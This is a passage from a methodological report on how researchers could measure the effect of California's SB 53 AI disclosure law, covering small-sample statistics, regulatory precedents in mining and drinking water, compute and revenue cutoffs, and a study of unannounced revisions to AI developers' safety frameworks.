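Difference-in-differences assumes that the law does not affect uncovered developers. This is hard to believe for a disclosure law, because uncovered developers can read the documents it makes public.

An uncovered developer can copy covered developers' published safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the best practice for each criterion from any of the 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. They also argue that once one company has published a commitment, its rivals have a harder time calling it impractical. A growing company may prepare early because it expects to cross the thresholds itself or because it has seen New York and Illinois follow California. Customers can also spread the practice, since a bank that gets a risk summary from one supplier of AI models may ask the next supplier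 for one. Nobody appears to have measured how often any of this happens among AI developers.

If the law affects uncovered developers in the same direction as covered ones, the estimate is too low, because the calculation subtracts part of the law's effect. In the invented study, suppose uncovered developers added one of their three practices after reading frameworks published because of SB 53. Without the law they would have added two, and so would the covered developers, so the law's effect on covered developers is 5 − 2 = 3. If all three practices came from copying, the effect is 5. An estimate of zero could therefore mean that the law had no effect or that it affected both groups equally.

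Spillover can also make the estimate too high. Customers who dislike a covered developer's new restrictions might move to an uncovered one, which then drops a planned safety practice to keep them. If this led the uncovered group to add three practices instead of four, the law's true effect on covered developers would be 1, not the estimated 2.

A researcher can look for spillover by splitting the uncovered developers into two groups. If the law is affecting uncovered developers indirectly, those that sell to large businesses or are close to the thresholds should change more than the rest. Three uncovered developers are barely enough to split this way.

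### How much nine developers can show

Even with a perfect control group, an estimate of 2 from nine companies could be due to chance. For example, one developer might have hired an energetic head of safety in 2026, and another might have lost one.

The usual statistical tests are unreliable here because they assume many cases in both groups. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) applies a standard test to simulated data with no real effect, 100 untreated cases and between one and five treated ones. The test should wrongly detect an effect 5% of the time, but it did so 84% of the time with one treated case, 35% with two and 15% with five. Adding untreated cases would not solve the problem, because the estimate does not settle on the true effect while the treated group stays small (Alvarez and Ferman, 2023, *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences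 with Few Treated Clusters*).

A permutation test has fewer requirements. It assumes that if the law had no effect, the label "covered" is arbitrary, and any six of the nine developers could have carried it. The researcher recalculates the estimate for every possible choice of six. The p-value is the share of these estimates that are at least as large as the real one.

Suppose the six covered developers gained 8, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 2 practices, and the three uncovered ones gained 5, 3 and 1. The averages are 5 and 3, as before. There are 84 ways to choose six developers from nine, and 11 of them give an estimate of 2 or more, so the p-value is 11/84, or 0.13. Counting estimates of minus 2 or less as well gives 22/84, or 0.26. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05, so this result would not persuade many of them that the law had worked.

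The test's p-value also has a minimum. The real assignment always counts as one of the 84, so p can't fall below 1/84, or about 0.012, however large the change. With eight covered developers and one uncovered, there are only nine assignments, and the minimum is 1/9, or about 0.11. Such a study could not reach the 0.05 level even if all eight covered developers adopted every practice on the list and the ninth adopted none. Alvarez and colleagues give the same arithmetic for a single treated case, which needs at least 20 untreated ones for a test at the 5% level. A study that compared Meta alone with eight signatories of the EU Code could not reach that level either. Comparing Meta with all 21 full signatories would lower the minimum to 1/22, or about 0.045, but the code's safety chapter is relevant to only a few of them.

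A small p-value would still not prove that SB 53 caused the difference. The test shuffles the labels as though any developer could have been covered, but the legislature chose to cover the large ones. If large developers were improving faster anyway, that alone could produce a low p-value. The test also works badly when some developers' scores are much noisier than others', which is likely if one company releases six models a year and another releases one.

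Counting model releases instead of developers adds little independent evidence. Nine developers with ten releases each give 90 observations, but the law covers companies, and a company's releases share its staff, budget and policies. If a developer creates a red team in March, the improvement in all its later releases comes from that one decision. Alvarez and colleagues note that the standard method of allowing for this dependence gives almost the same answer as reducing each case to a single average change, which here leaves nine numbers and 84 assignments.

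Extra releases make each developer's average more reliable, but only up to a point. Suppose half the random variation (variance) in a developer's score comes from quirks of particular releases and half from factors that all its releases share. Averaging ten releases removes nine-tenths of the first half and none of the second, so 55% of the variance remains, and averaging a thousand would still leave about 50%.

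### Methods for small groups

Econometricians have developed several methods for studies with few treated cases. Most rely on information beyond those cases, which is rarely available for AI developers.

The method of Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber, which Alvarez and colleagues describe as a leading example, uses the spread of changes among untreated cases to judge how much a treated case might have changed by chance. This works for comparing one American state with dozens of others, but three uncovered developers are too few to establish a normal spread. A refinement by Bruno Ferman and Cristine Pinto adjusts for small cases being noisier, which would suit this field, but it also needs a large untreated group.

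Another method, which tests the result by flipping signs, starts by subtracting the uncovered group's average change from each covered developer's change. In the invented study this leaves 5, 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1, which add up to 12. If the law did nothing, each number was as likely to be negative as positive, so the researcher tries all 64 combinations of signs and counts how many totals are at least as far from zero as 12. Six are, so the p-value is 6/64, or about 0.09. The method can reach the 5% level only with six or more covered developers, and the invented study has exactly six.

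But the method also assumes that the researcher knows the uncovered average almost exactly, and here that average comes from three companies. If the average had been 4 instead of 3, the p-value would have been 0.38. The method gave a p-value of 0.09, lower than the permutation test's 0.26 for the same data, because it ignores the uncertainty about the uncovered companies.

A researcher could instead compare a developer with its own past, testing whether its first quarter under the law differs from earlier ones. Quarterly scores from January 2024 would give eight quarters before SB 53 and one after, so the smallest possible p-value is again 1/9. The test also assumes that the developer's practices were fairly stable or changed predictably before 2026, which probably isn't true because many companies wrote their first frameworks in 2024 or 2025.

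*Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) proposes shuffling the "before" and "after" labels as well as the group labels, which produces far more combinations and so lowers the smallest p-value the test can give. The extra combinations help only if the periods are interchangeable when the law has no effect. Safety scores don't meet that condition if each year's scores build on the previous year's, so a lower p-value from this test would deserve little trust. Alvarez and Ferman have extended the older methods to treatments that start at different times in different places, but this helps little here because the California, New York and Illinois laws cover largely the same companies.

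Synthetic control improves the choice of comparison but does not address the problem of chance. It weights the uncovered cases so that their average closely tracks the covered case before the law, rather than counting them all equally. The estimated effect is the gap between the covered case and that weighted average after the law. Alvarez and colleagues mention a well-known study that used the method with data from other countries to estimate how West Germany's economy would have developed without reunification.

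In standard synthetic control, the weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so the synthetic developer can never score higher than the highest-scoring real control. If the three uncovered developers started with 4, 6 and 8 practices and the covered developers averaged 14, no set of weights could produce a score above 8. Relaxing the rules would allow a match, but only by projecting well beyond anything the small developers had done. The history is also short, and with few early scores to match, some combination of weights may fit by accident. Synthetic control might help with a covered developer just above the thresholds whose practices resemble those of several companies just below them, but it seems to offer very little for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

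### The mine-safety precedent

The same basic design has worked where there were many more cases. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a US law mainly about financial reform, also required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, to report on the safety of their mines. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), the rule that put this into effect, requires them to list violations, citations, related legal actions and deaths in their regular financial reports. They must also file a separate notice, Form 8-K, when they receive certain serious orders from the Mine Safety and Health Administration.

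All this information was already public on that agency's website. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) used this duplication in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* to separate the effect of putting facts in financial reports from the effect of revealing them for the first time. They compared mines belonging to SEC-registered owners with other mines, before and after the change. There were 151 registered owners, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*.

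The registered owners' mines became safer relative to the others, with citations per hour of inspection falling by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Productivity fell by 0.9%, according to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, an account from Chicago Booth, the business school where three of the four researchers worked. The drop in productivity suggests that the companies changed more than their paperwork, since a change in paperwork alone would have given them little reason to become less productive.

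The choice of outcomes makes the result more convincing. Government inspectors write the citations, so a mine owner can't reduce them by drafting a better report, and dividing citations by inspection hours prevents a drop in inspections from looking like an improvement in safety. Injury figures are weaker evidence because operators report them, and registered owners had a new reason to under-report. The citation rate and the injury figures fell by similar amounts, so under-reporting is less likely to explain the whole result.

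Investors seem to have driven the change. Chicago Booth reports that when a company disclosed an imminent-danger order on Form 8-K, mutual funds cut their holdings by more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the safety agency's website. The median share-price reaction to a citation was 1.4 percentage points worse when it appeared on both the form and the website. Financial firms made about half of the downloads of these notices, and the news media made about a quarter.

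The study leaves some doubt about what would have happened without the new rule. Registered companies attract more attention from shareholders and the press than private ones, so rising public concern about mining accidents would probably have put more pressure on them anyway. Hans Christensen, the study's lead author, later raised a different concern in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (2022). Registered companies may leave the most dangerous mines to owners who don't have to disclose, and there is little evidence that those owners run them better.

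Such transfers could also distort the estimate. If registered companies own ten mines, nine with one injury a year and one with 11, they average two injuries per mine. If they then sell the dangerous mine to a private owner, their average falls to one and the private owners' average probably rises, although no miner is safer. A researcher can avoid this by keeping each mine in its original group. Similarly, a covered AI developer could leave a risky product to an uncovered rival, and a study that followed only the developers would show an improvement.

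Christensen and colleagues' result is good evidence that a disclosure rule can change conduct even when it reveals nothing new. This matters for SB 53 because the large developers were already publishing frameworks before the law required it. But mine owners had to publish violations that inspectors had found, whereas AI developers publish their own accounts of their methods. The mining rule also informed shareholders of violations, and they could respond by selling their shares. SB 53's public reports might reach customers and investors with similar power over a developer, but the quarterly summaries on internal use go confidentially to a state office, so customers and investors can't react to them.

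## Using the revenue and compute cutoffs

Mine owners registered with the SEC differ from other owners in many ways besides their disclosure duties. A size cutoff in a law can give a fairer comparison, because cases just above the cutoff should closely resemble those just below it, but the law covers only one group. Economists call this design regression discontinuity.

The café rule covered cafés with more than 20 seats. An inspector using this design would compare only cafés with 17 to 20 seats and cafés with 21 to 24. Larger cafés may be cleaner even without the rule, so the inspector fits one line to the scores of cafés below the cutoff and another to the scores of cafés above it, then extends both lines to the cutoff. If the line for the smaller cafés reaches 75 points there and the line for the larger ones reaches 78, the rule's estimated effect is 3 points. This estimate applies only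 to cafés of about that size. The inspector needs dozens of cafés near the cutoff, and the comparison fails if owners have removed a seat or two to escape the rule.

### The drinking-water studies

A 1996 amendment to the US Safe Drinking Water Act created a cutoff of this kind. It required local water suppliers to report to their customers every year on contaminants and any violations of water standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to households, while smaller ones only had to make it available. The first reports came out in 1999 and covered 1998.

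Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the requirement to mail reports led larger suppliers to cut total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Their own summary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, reports that large suppliers had previously averaged about one violation every two years. A fall of 30% to 44% would make that about one every three years or slightly fewer.

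The researchers did not rely only on suppliers close to 10,000 customers. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the analysis nationally and set out the equation:

v_it = θ(T_i × Post_t) + δ₁(Post_t × size_i) + δ₂(Post_t × size_i)² + u_i + γ_st + ε_it

Here v_it is the number of health violations by supplier i in year t. T_i is 1 for suppliers above the cutoff and 0 for the rest, and Post_t is 1 from 1998 onwards. u_i captures each supplier's usual level of violations, γ_st captures whatever affected all suppliers in the same state that year, and ε_it is random variation. The two size terms allow larger suppliers to have improved more after 1998 for reasons unrelated to the cutoff. The estimated effect, θ, is the extra change at the cutoff. This design combines difference-in-differences with the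 logic of regression discontinuity and can use suppliers of every size.

The national study covered 46,900 suppliers and also used a lower cutoff of 500 customers. Suppliers above it had to publish their reports, for example in a local newspaper, while smaller ones only had to provide a report on request. Publication reduced health violations by 0.039 per supplier per year, or 33% of the average of 0.119. Mailing had no significant effect in the main models, but a small one in a model that combined all the cutoffs. The national data therefore suggest that disclosure reduced violations, but they give little support to the Massachusetts finding about mailing.

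The 33% figure may depend on the larger suppliers. When the researchers dropped suppliers with 10,000 or more customers and kept both size terms, they could no longer detect an effect. The remaining suppliers are the ones closest to the 500-customer cutoff, where the design should be most convincing.

The two studies also explain the improvement differently. After the Massachusetts study, Bennear and Olmstead thought that suppliers probably feared a political reaction from customers. The national study found no consistent difference by customers' income, education or politics, so Baker and colleagues favoured the explanation that managers who had to report violations learned from them and improved their processes. They reached this view largely by elimination, without data on those processes. Most water customers have no other supplier, so if this explanation is right, a disclosure law can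 work without market pressure such as the investor pressure that seems to have mattered in mining. In that case, even SB 53's confidential summaries might change what a developer does.

These studies were feasible because suppliers already had to report violations to their state, which gave the researchers eight years of earlier data on the same outcome. The legal limits on contaminants also defined a violation the same way for every supplier, and a supplier can't easily change the number of people it serves. However, federal auditors estimated that states correctly passed on only 76% of health violations, and earlier research had found suppliers sampling their water strategically to avoid detecting violations.

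### Too few developers near the cutoffs

A similar study of SB 53's $500 million revenue cutoff would need dozens of developers that earn between, say, $400 million and $600 million and have trained a model above 10^26 operations. Only about a dozen developers are worth studying, and several belong to companies that earn hundreds of times the cutoff. Extending a trend from Google, Microsoft and Meta down to $500 million would be guesswork, because a company that size resembles none of them.

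Even if a few developers happened to fall near the revenue cutoff, comparing them would not help much. With one developer just below the cutoff and one just above, the smallest possible p-value in a permutation test is 1/2. With three on each side, it is 1/20, which reaches the 5% level only if the three covered developers all improved more than the other three. The result would also apply only to companies with about $500 million in revenue, but legislators mostly want to know about the largest developers.

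### Working out who is covered

Outsiders can't always tell which side of the compute cutoff a developer is on. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of covered companies at about five to eight, but also says 10^26 operations is several orders of magnitude beyond current training runs, which would mean no existing model qualifies. These claims can't both be right, because a company needs a model of that size to fall under either tier.

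At least one model exceeds the compute cutoff of 10^26 operations. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, more than four times the cutoff, and considers this figure relatively precise. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, before California passed the law. GPT-4, from 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, about a fifth of the cutoff. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027.

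A count of five to eight companies is plausible, but public estimates do not establish it. Brookings names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as examples. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, puts only one of their models above the compute cutoff, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI calls that figure speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. It puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 and Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2 × 10^25, has no figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lists no Microsoft model.

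These companies have probably moved well past the cutoff since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, in 2025. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a tenth of OpenAI's capacity, running at 40% of peak speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about 17 days. OpenAI also uses its chips to serve customers and run experiments, so this shows only that it easily had enough computing power to train a model of that size.

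SB 53's definitions add further uncertainty:

- Fine-tuning counts, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in its initial training crosses the cutoff if later stages add 3 × 10^25. Developers rarely publish either number.
- Where developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores, and those estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.
- Affiliates' revenue counts, so a laboratory with $50 million in sales is in the upper tier if its parent company earns billions. Outsiders may not know whether a large investor has enough control to count as an affiliate.

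Misclassifying which developers are covered makes a law look weaker than it is. Suppose the law adds three safety practices at every developer it covers. A researcher labels six developers as covered and three as uncovered, but two of the six are actually uncovered and one of the three is actually covered. The average effect is then 3 × 4/6 = 2 practices in the first group and 3 × 1/3 = 1 in the second, so subtracting the second from the first gives an estimate of 1 instead of 3.

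The estimated effect equals the true effect multiplied by (1 − a − b), where a is the share of developers classified as covered that are actually uncovered, and b is the share classified as uncovered that are actually covered. This assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the law and that classification errors are unrelated to how developers respond to it. A researcher who guesses coverage from the quality of a company's safety documents would violate the second assumption and could overstate the effect.

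Baker and colleagues had a milder version of the problem because they had to assign suppliers to groups using 2014 populations. Their result held when they left out suppliers within 10%, 20% and 30% of the 500-customer cutoff. AI researchers have too few models to do the same. Leaving out every model within a factor of 2.2 of 10^26 would remove Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth from Epoch AI's list, and Grok-3 would be the only model left with an estimate above the cutoff.

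A company's own statement is usually better evidence of whether the law covers it. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, explains how its practices fit California's rules. A developer might accept a duty out of caution when the law doesn't apply to it, but whether a company believes it is covered may matter more to a study of behaviour than its exact compute.

### Comparing the two tiers

SB 53 has a revenue cutoff and a compute cutoff, which together divide developers into four groups. The basic report requirement depends only on compute, while the framework requirement also depends on revenue. The table shows invented one-year changes in the average number of safety practices.

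| | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| No model above 10^26 operations | No duties: +2 | No duties: +4 |
| Model above 10^26 operations | Basic report: +3 | Basic report and framework: +6 |

Among developers with a model above the compute cutoff, the richer ones added three more practices than the others. But richer developers also added two more where neither group had any duties, so money alone could explain two of the three. The remaining one is the estimated effect of being in the upper tier:

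(6 − 3) − (4 − 2) = 1

The calculation assumes that higher revenue would have made the same difference at both levels of compute. This is doubtful because a rich company training small models may have little interest in catastrophic risk. The result also combines the effects of everything that differs between the tiers, including the risk summaries, the anonymous reporting process and the civil penalties, so it can't isolate the effect of the written framework.

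One way to check the comparison is to look at items that both tiers must publish, such as intended uses and restrictions on use. If upper-tier developers also expand these descriptions more than lower-tier developers do, they may simply have become more diligent about all their paperwork, perhaps because of the threat of penalties.

The main difficulty is finding developers for the lower tier. A company needs enough money to train a very large model but no more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up could meet both conditions by raising enough from investors. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At the same price per operation, training a model at the compute cutoff would cost about three times as much, or very roughly $100 million. But there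 may be only one or two such companies in any year, and a result based on them could reflect a single manager's decision.

### Developers that change status

Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year, a growing developer can enter the upper tier on a known date. Suppose a developer with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations earns $450 million in 2026 and $650 million in 2027. It is in the lower tier throughout 2027 and becomes subject to the framework duty on 1 January 2028. A researcher could compare how its practices changed during 2028 with how practices changed at developers that stayed in the same tier.

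If developers' duties changed in different years, it would be easier to separate the law's effects from those of other events. Everything that happened to the industry in January 2026 coincides with SB 53's start, but only one developer's duties would change in January 2028. If four developers' duties changed in four different years, there would be 24 possible orders, so a permutation test could give a p-value as low as 1/24, or about 0.04.

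The fastest-growing companies come under the law first, but that test treats the order as arbitrary. A developer whose revenue has jumped from $450 million to $650 million can afford more safety staff and has more customers asking about risk. By the autumn it will probably know it is going to cross the cutoff, so it may start preparing before January. A developer whose revenue later fell below $500 million would be an interesting comparison, because it could drop practices it had adopted only because of the law.

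Few of the known crossings are useful for this purpose. xAI crossed the compute cutoff with Grok-3, and Anthropic may have done so with Claude Opus 4, but both models came out before SB 53 took effect. Mistral could plausibly cross it later. Training Mistral Large 2 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so a successor trained with five times as much compute would put Mistral in the lower tier, or in the upper tier if its revenue also exceeded $500 million. However, the EU Code would already give it similar duties in Europe.

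Nvidia, ByteDance and Huawei also had models between 10^25 and 10^26 on Epoch AI's list. All three earn far more than $500 million, so their first model above the compute cutoff would put them directly into the upper tier, without a period when only the basic report was required. The list ends in mid-2025, so some of them may already have crossed that cutoff.

A change in the legal cutoff could produce better evidence than a company growing past it. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers say that choosing which companies to cover is one of the decisions California makes as it implements the law. If the legislature lowered the revenue cutoff to $250 million, developers earning between $250 million and $500 million would take on the framework duty without having grown.

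### Staying below a cutoff on purpose

A developer might hold down its compute or revenue to avoid the law, which would bias a comparison of developers just above and just below the cutoff. Suppose that without the law, ten developers would be just below a cutoff and ten just above, and each group would contain five careful developers with 12 safety practices each and five careless ones with 8. Both groups would average 10. If the five careless developers above the cutoff shrink to escape the law, those left above it average 12 and those below average 9.3. The comparison would then show a gap of 2.7 practices even though no developer changed its safety methods.

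Economists use a bunching test to look for avoidance. They count the companies at each size, fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the cutoff, and use the curve to estimate how many companies would be near the cutoff without the law. If there are far more companies just below the cutoff than estimated, this suggests some are staying small deliberately.

The best-known example involves section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a company's outside auditor to confirm the quality of its internal controls over financial reporting. Companies are exempt from this audit if their public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders own, is below $75 million.

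Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected about 161,000 yearly figures for public float from 1993 to 2015. From 2003 onwards, 1,272 observations fell between $66 million and $75 million, compared with an expected 1,121, an excess of about 12 companies a year. There was no excess before 2003, when companies had no reason to stay below $75 million, and the later excess had almost disappeared by 2010.

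Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies stayed small by cutting investment, paying out more to shareholders or reducing the number of shares that outsiders held. Later work that Dharmapala cites found that some companies classified more shares as belonging to insiders, which lowered the reported float without changing the business. An AI developer could similarly count less of its computing work as training.

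Researchers disagree about what the bunching implies about the cost of these rules. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, use it to calculate compliance costs. In an earlier version, which they summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2021, they found bunching at cutoffs of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, but only in years when the rules applied. They put the cost of the $75 million rules at $122,000 a year for a company on the borderline between avoiding them and complying. Dharmapala considers the bunching modest and objects that their calculation assumes companies reduce their float only by borrowing more. Without knowing how much it costs to stay small, a researcher can't tell whether a lack of bunching means that complying costs little or that staying below the cutoff costs too much.

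The bunching test is of little use for studying AI developers. Dharmapala considers even 161,000 observations few for this method. On Epoch AI's list, four models have estimates between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26, and only one falls between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26. Fewer models exist at larger sizes, so this drop could occur without bunching, and estimates that are off by a factor of two can easily put a model on the wrong side of the cutoff. One of the four, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, dates from 2023, before SB 53 existed. There is also no clean earlier period for comparison, because a federal executive order had used the same threshold since 2023, according to Brookings.

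Critics of SB 53 have warned that companies might stay just below the cutoffs, according to Brookings, but that is not evidence that any company has. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a commercial explanation for why OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's initial training than for its predecessor's, which could be mistaken for avoidance. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI was disappointed that the much larger GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Training a smaller model would also not have freed OpenAI from the law if it had already trained one above 10^26, because SB 53 covers any developer that has done so.

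It would be harder to detect developers using revenue to avoid the rules. A developer on track for $505 million in annual revenue could put off the framework duty for a year by moving a $10 million contract from December to January, which would cost it far less than giving up the sale. Its annual revenue would look ordinary, and only its contracts and internal messages could show why it had waited.

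## Comparing safety frameworks before and after a law

There are few developers to compare, but their safety frameworks provide more data, because each contains dozens of commitments and several companies have revised theirs more than once. A researcher can compare versions from before and after a law took effect and record which commitments became stronger, became weaker or disappeared. The comparison covers only what developers promise to do, but those promises matter under SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

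### Turning documents into data

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) appears to be the first systematic study of how these frameworks change. Louis Yiven Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the frameworks of the 12 developers that published one after the Seoul summit and examined how much of each revision a reader could learn from the developer's own account. Most of the procedure would suit any study of a law's effect on frameworks.

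The researcher first has to find every version, including files that a developer replaced without changing the version number. Zhu worked from developers' pages and announcements, then the Internet Archive, and stored a digital fingerprint of each file so others can check they have the same text. The collection lists 43 framework files and nine companion documents, three of which Zhu could not retrieve.

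Developers had replaced nine of the framework files without changing the version label. Most replacements fixed a link or a spelling, but Meta's March 2025 replacement for version 1.1 changed two commitments. The framework no longer applied to models that only matched the best existing ones, and the condition for withholding a model referred to a "threat scenario" instead of a "catastrophic outcome". A researcher with only the second file would miss these changes, and one with only the first would date them to version 2, a year too late.

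The researcher next splits each version into commitments. Zhu counts any statement that commits the developer to a practice, from "must" down to "may", and treats a plain description such as "we test every model" as a firm commitment. The researcher then matches each commitment with the passage on the same subject in the next version and looks for commitments that are new in that version.

A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose or what follows from a test result. Rewording and renumbering alone don't count. The number of material changes also depends on small rules about wording. Zhu treats a list after "including" as defining the commitment's scope, so deleting an item from it is material, but deleting an item from a list after "for example" is not.

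Each material change then gets one code for its direction and another for how well the developer announced it. These are some of Zhu's cases:

| Change | Direction | The developer's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Meta may deploy a high-risk model once safeguards have reduced the risk; before, the rule was not to release it | Weakened | Announced: the change log states the new rule |
| Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research no longer mentions a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate | Weakened | Partly announced: the company described its definitions as "sharpened" |
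| Microsoft discusses improvements to its framework every 12 months instead of every six | Weakened | Partly announced: the change log mentions the timing but not the direction |
| OpenAI's promise to enable outside research and government access became an option to use third-party evaluators | Weakened | Silent |
| Anthropic no longer promises to keep a list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | Removed | Silent |
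| Anthropic's plans for security audits survive only in a separate compliance document | Relocated | Silent |

When a commitment becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu codes it as weakened, which slightly biases the count toward weakening.

### Checking the coding

Another person applying the same rules should assign the same codes. The simplest check is the share of cases on which two coders agree, but this share can be high by chance when one code is very common. Two coders who each label a random 90% of changes "material" will agree on about 82% of them.

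Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the share of cases on which the coders disagree, and D_e is the share on which they would disagree by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders judge 100 changes. Both say "material" for 46, both say "not material" for another 46, and they disagree on eight. Of their 200 codes, 100 are "material" and 100 are "not material". Two codes drawn at random would differ with a probability of 2 × 100 × 100 / (200 × 199), or 0.503. The observed disagreement rate is 0.08, so alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.503 = 0.84.

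If a second pair of coders agrees on "material" 90 times and on "not material" only twice, the pool contains 188 "material" codes and 12 "not material" codes, D_e falls to 0.113, and alpha is 0.29. Both pairs agreed on 92% of cases, but the second pair has given little evidence that it can recognise an immaterial change.

Zhu used Anthropic's model Claude for the first round of coding and then reviewed many of the results. Three repeat runs by the same model agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 to 0.94 on whether a change was material and 0.90 to 0.91 on what happened to each commitment. Agreement was lower, at 0.76 to 0.80, on how far the developer had announced the change. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 cases. On the announcement question, their alphas against Zhu's final codes were only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff sets as the minimum for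 tentative conclusions.

No human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who calls this the study's most serious limitation and cites research showing that the accuracy of language-model coding varies by task and needs checking against human labels. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models from one family may misread a passage in the same way. Claude was also coding documents from its own maker, Anthropic, which account for 165 of the 392 changes in the main result. Nothing suggests that it favoured Anthropic, since it helped produce some of the least flattering figures for the company, but human coders would settle the question.

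Two people could code a random sample of 100 changes without seeing the model's answers, resolve their differences and then compare their labels with the model's. If the model labels 64% of changes silent, but people find that 10% of those were announced and 5% of the others were silent, the corrected rate is 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.05, or about 59%.

A study of a law's effect needs this check separately for each period. If the model tends to overlook announcements in long change logs, and change logs became longer after the law, more changes would seem to go unannounced even if developers had become more open. The coders should also not know which version of a framework came first. If they still call most changes weakenings when researchers secretly swap the two versions, the pattern comes from the coders rather than the frameworks.

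### How much change goes unannounced

Zhu defines the silent revision rate in two ways. M is the number of material changes in a revision, S the number that the developer's account does not identify at all, and P the number that it identifies only in part:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

The study traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions. The pairs came from only seven developers because the other five had not revised their frameworks. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the rates are calculated from the other eight pairs. Those pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. Counting both groups gives a strict rate of 64% (252/392), and counting only the silent changes gives a lenient rate of 30% (118/392).

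The two rates depend on different judgements. Zhu's strict figure fell only from 67% to 64% during the checks. The lenient figure fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reread the disputed cases and decided that many "silent" changes were partly announced. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments, and treating a section as announced if the developer announced any change in it, lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

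Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. This share excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of which Meta added in a single revision. Counting these additions, slightly under half of all changes weakened, removed or moved a commitment, so it would be wrong to conclude that the frameworks simply shrank.

Developers were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure the gap almost disappears (33% compared with 30%), which suggests that companies usually mention the subject of a weakened commitment but not the direction of the change. Zhu does not conclude that companies were hiding weakenings, because the people who write change logs may be more eager to describe what they have added.

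These figures exclude revisions that the developer published with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every insertion and deletion. Anthropic has done this five times, though not for its largest revision. Zhu gives redlined revisions a silent rate of zero by definition and admits that this is partly circular, since a redline doesn't show which edits matter. Zhu also has no comparable figures from other regulated industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

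### Before and after 1 January 2026

SB 53 requires large developers to justify any material modification of their frameworks, so their accounts of revisions might have improved once the law took effect. Zhu grouped the eight revisions by the date of the later version.

| Revision | Period | Material changes | Silent or partly announced | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Before | 79 | 44 | 56% |
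| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Before | 42 | 24 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Before | 32 | 24 | 75% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | After | 86 | 58 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | After | 27 | 13 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | After | 81 | 54 | 67% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | After | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | After | 24 | 17 | 71% |

The strict rate rose from 60% (92 of 153 changes) to 67% (160 of 239). The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78% to 72%, a measure that also includes xAI's revisions. Zhu accepts that there are too few revisions to support a causal claim, but adds that the new duty "coincided with no reduction in silence".

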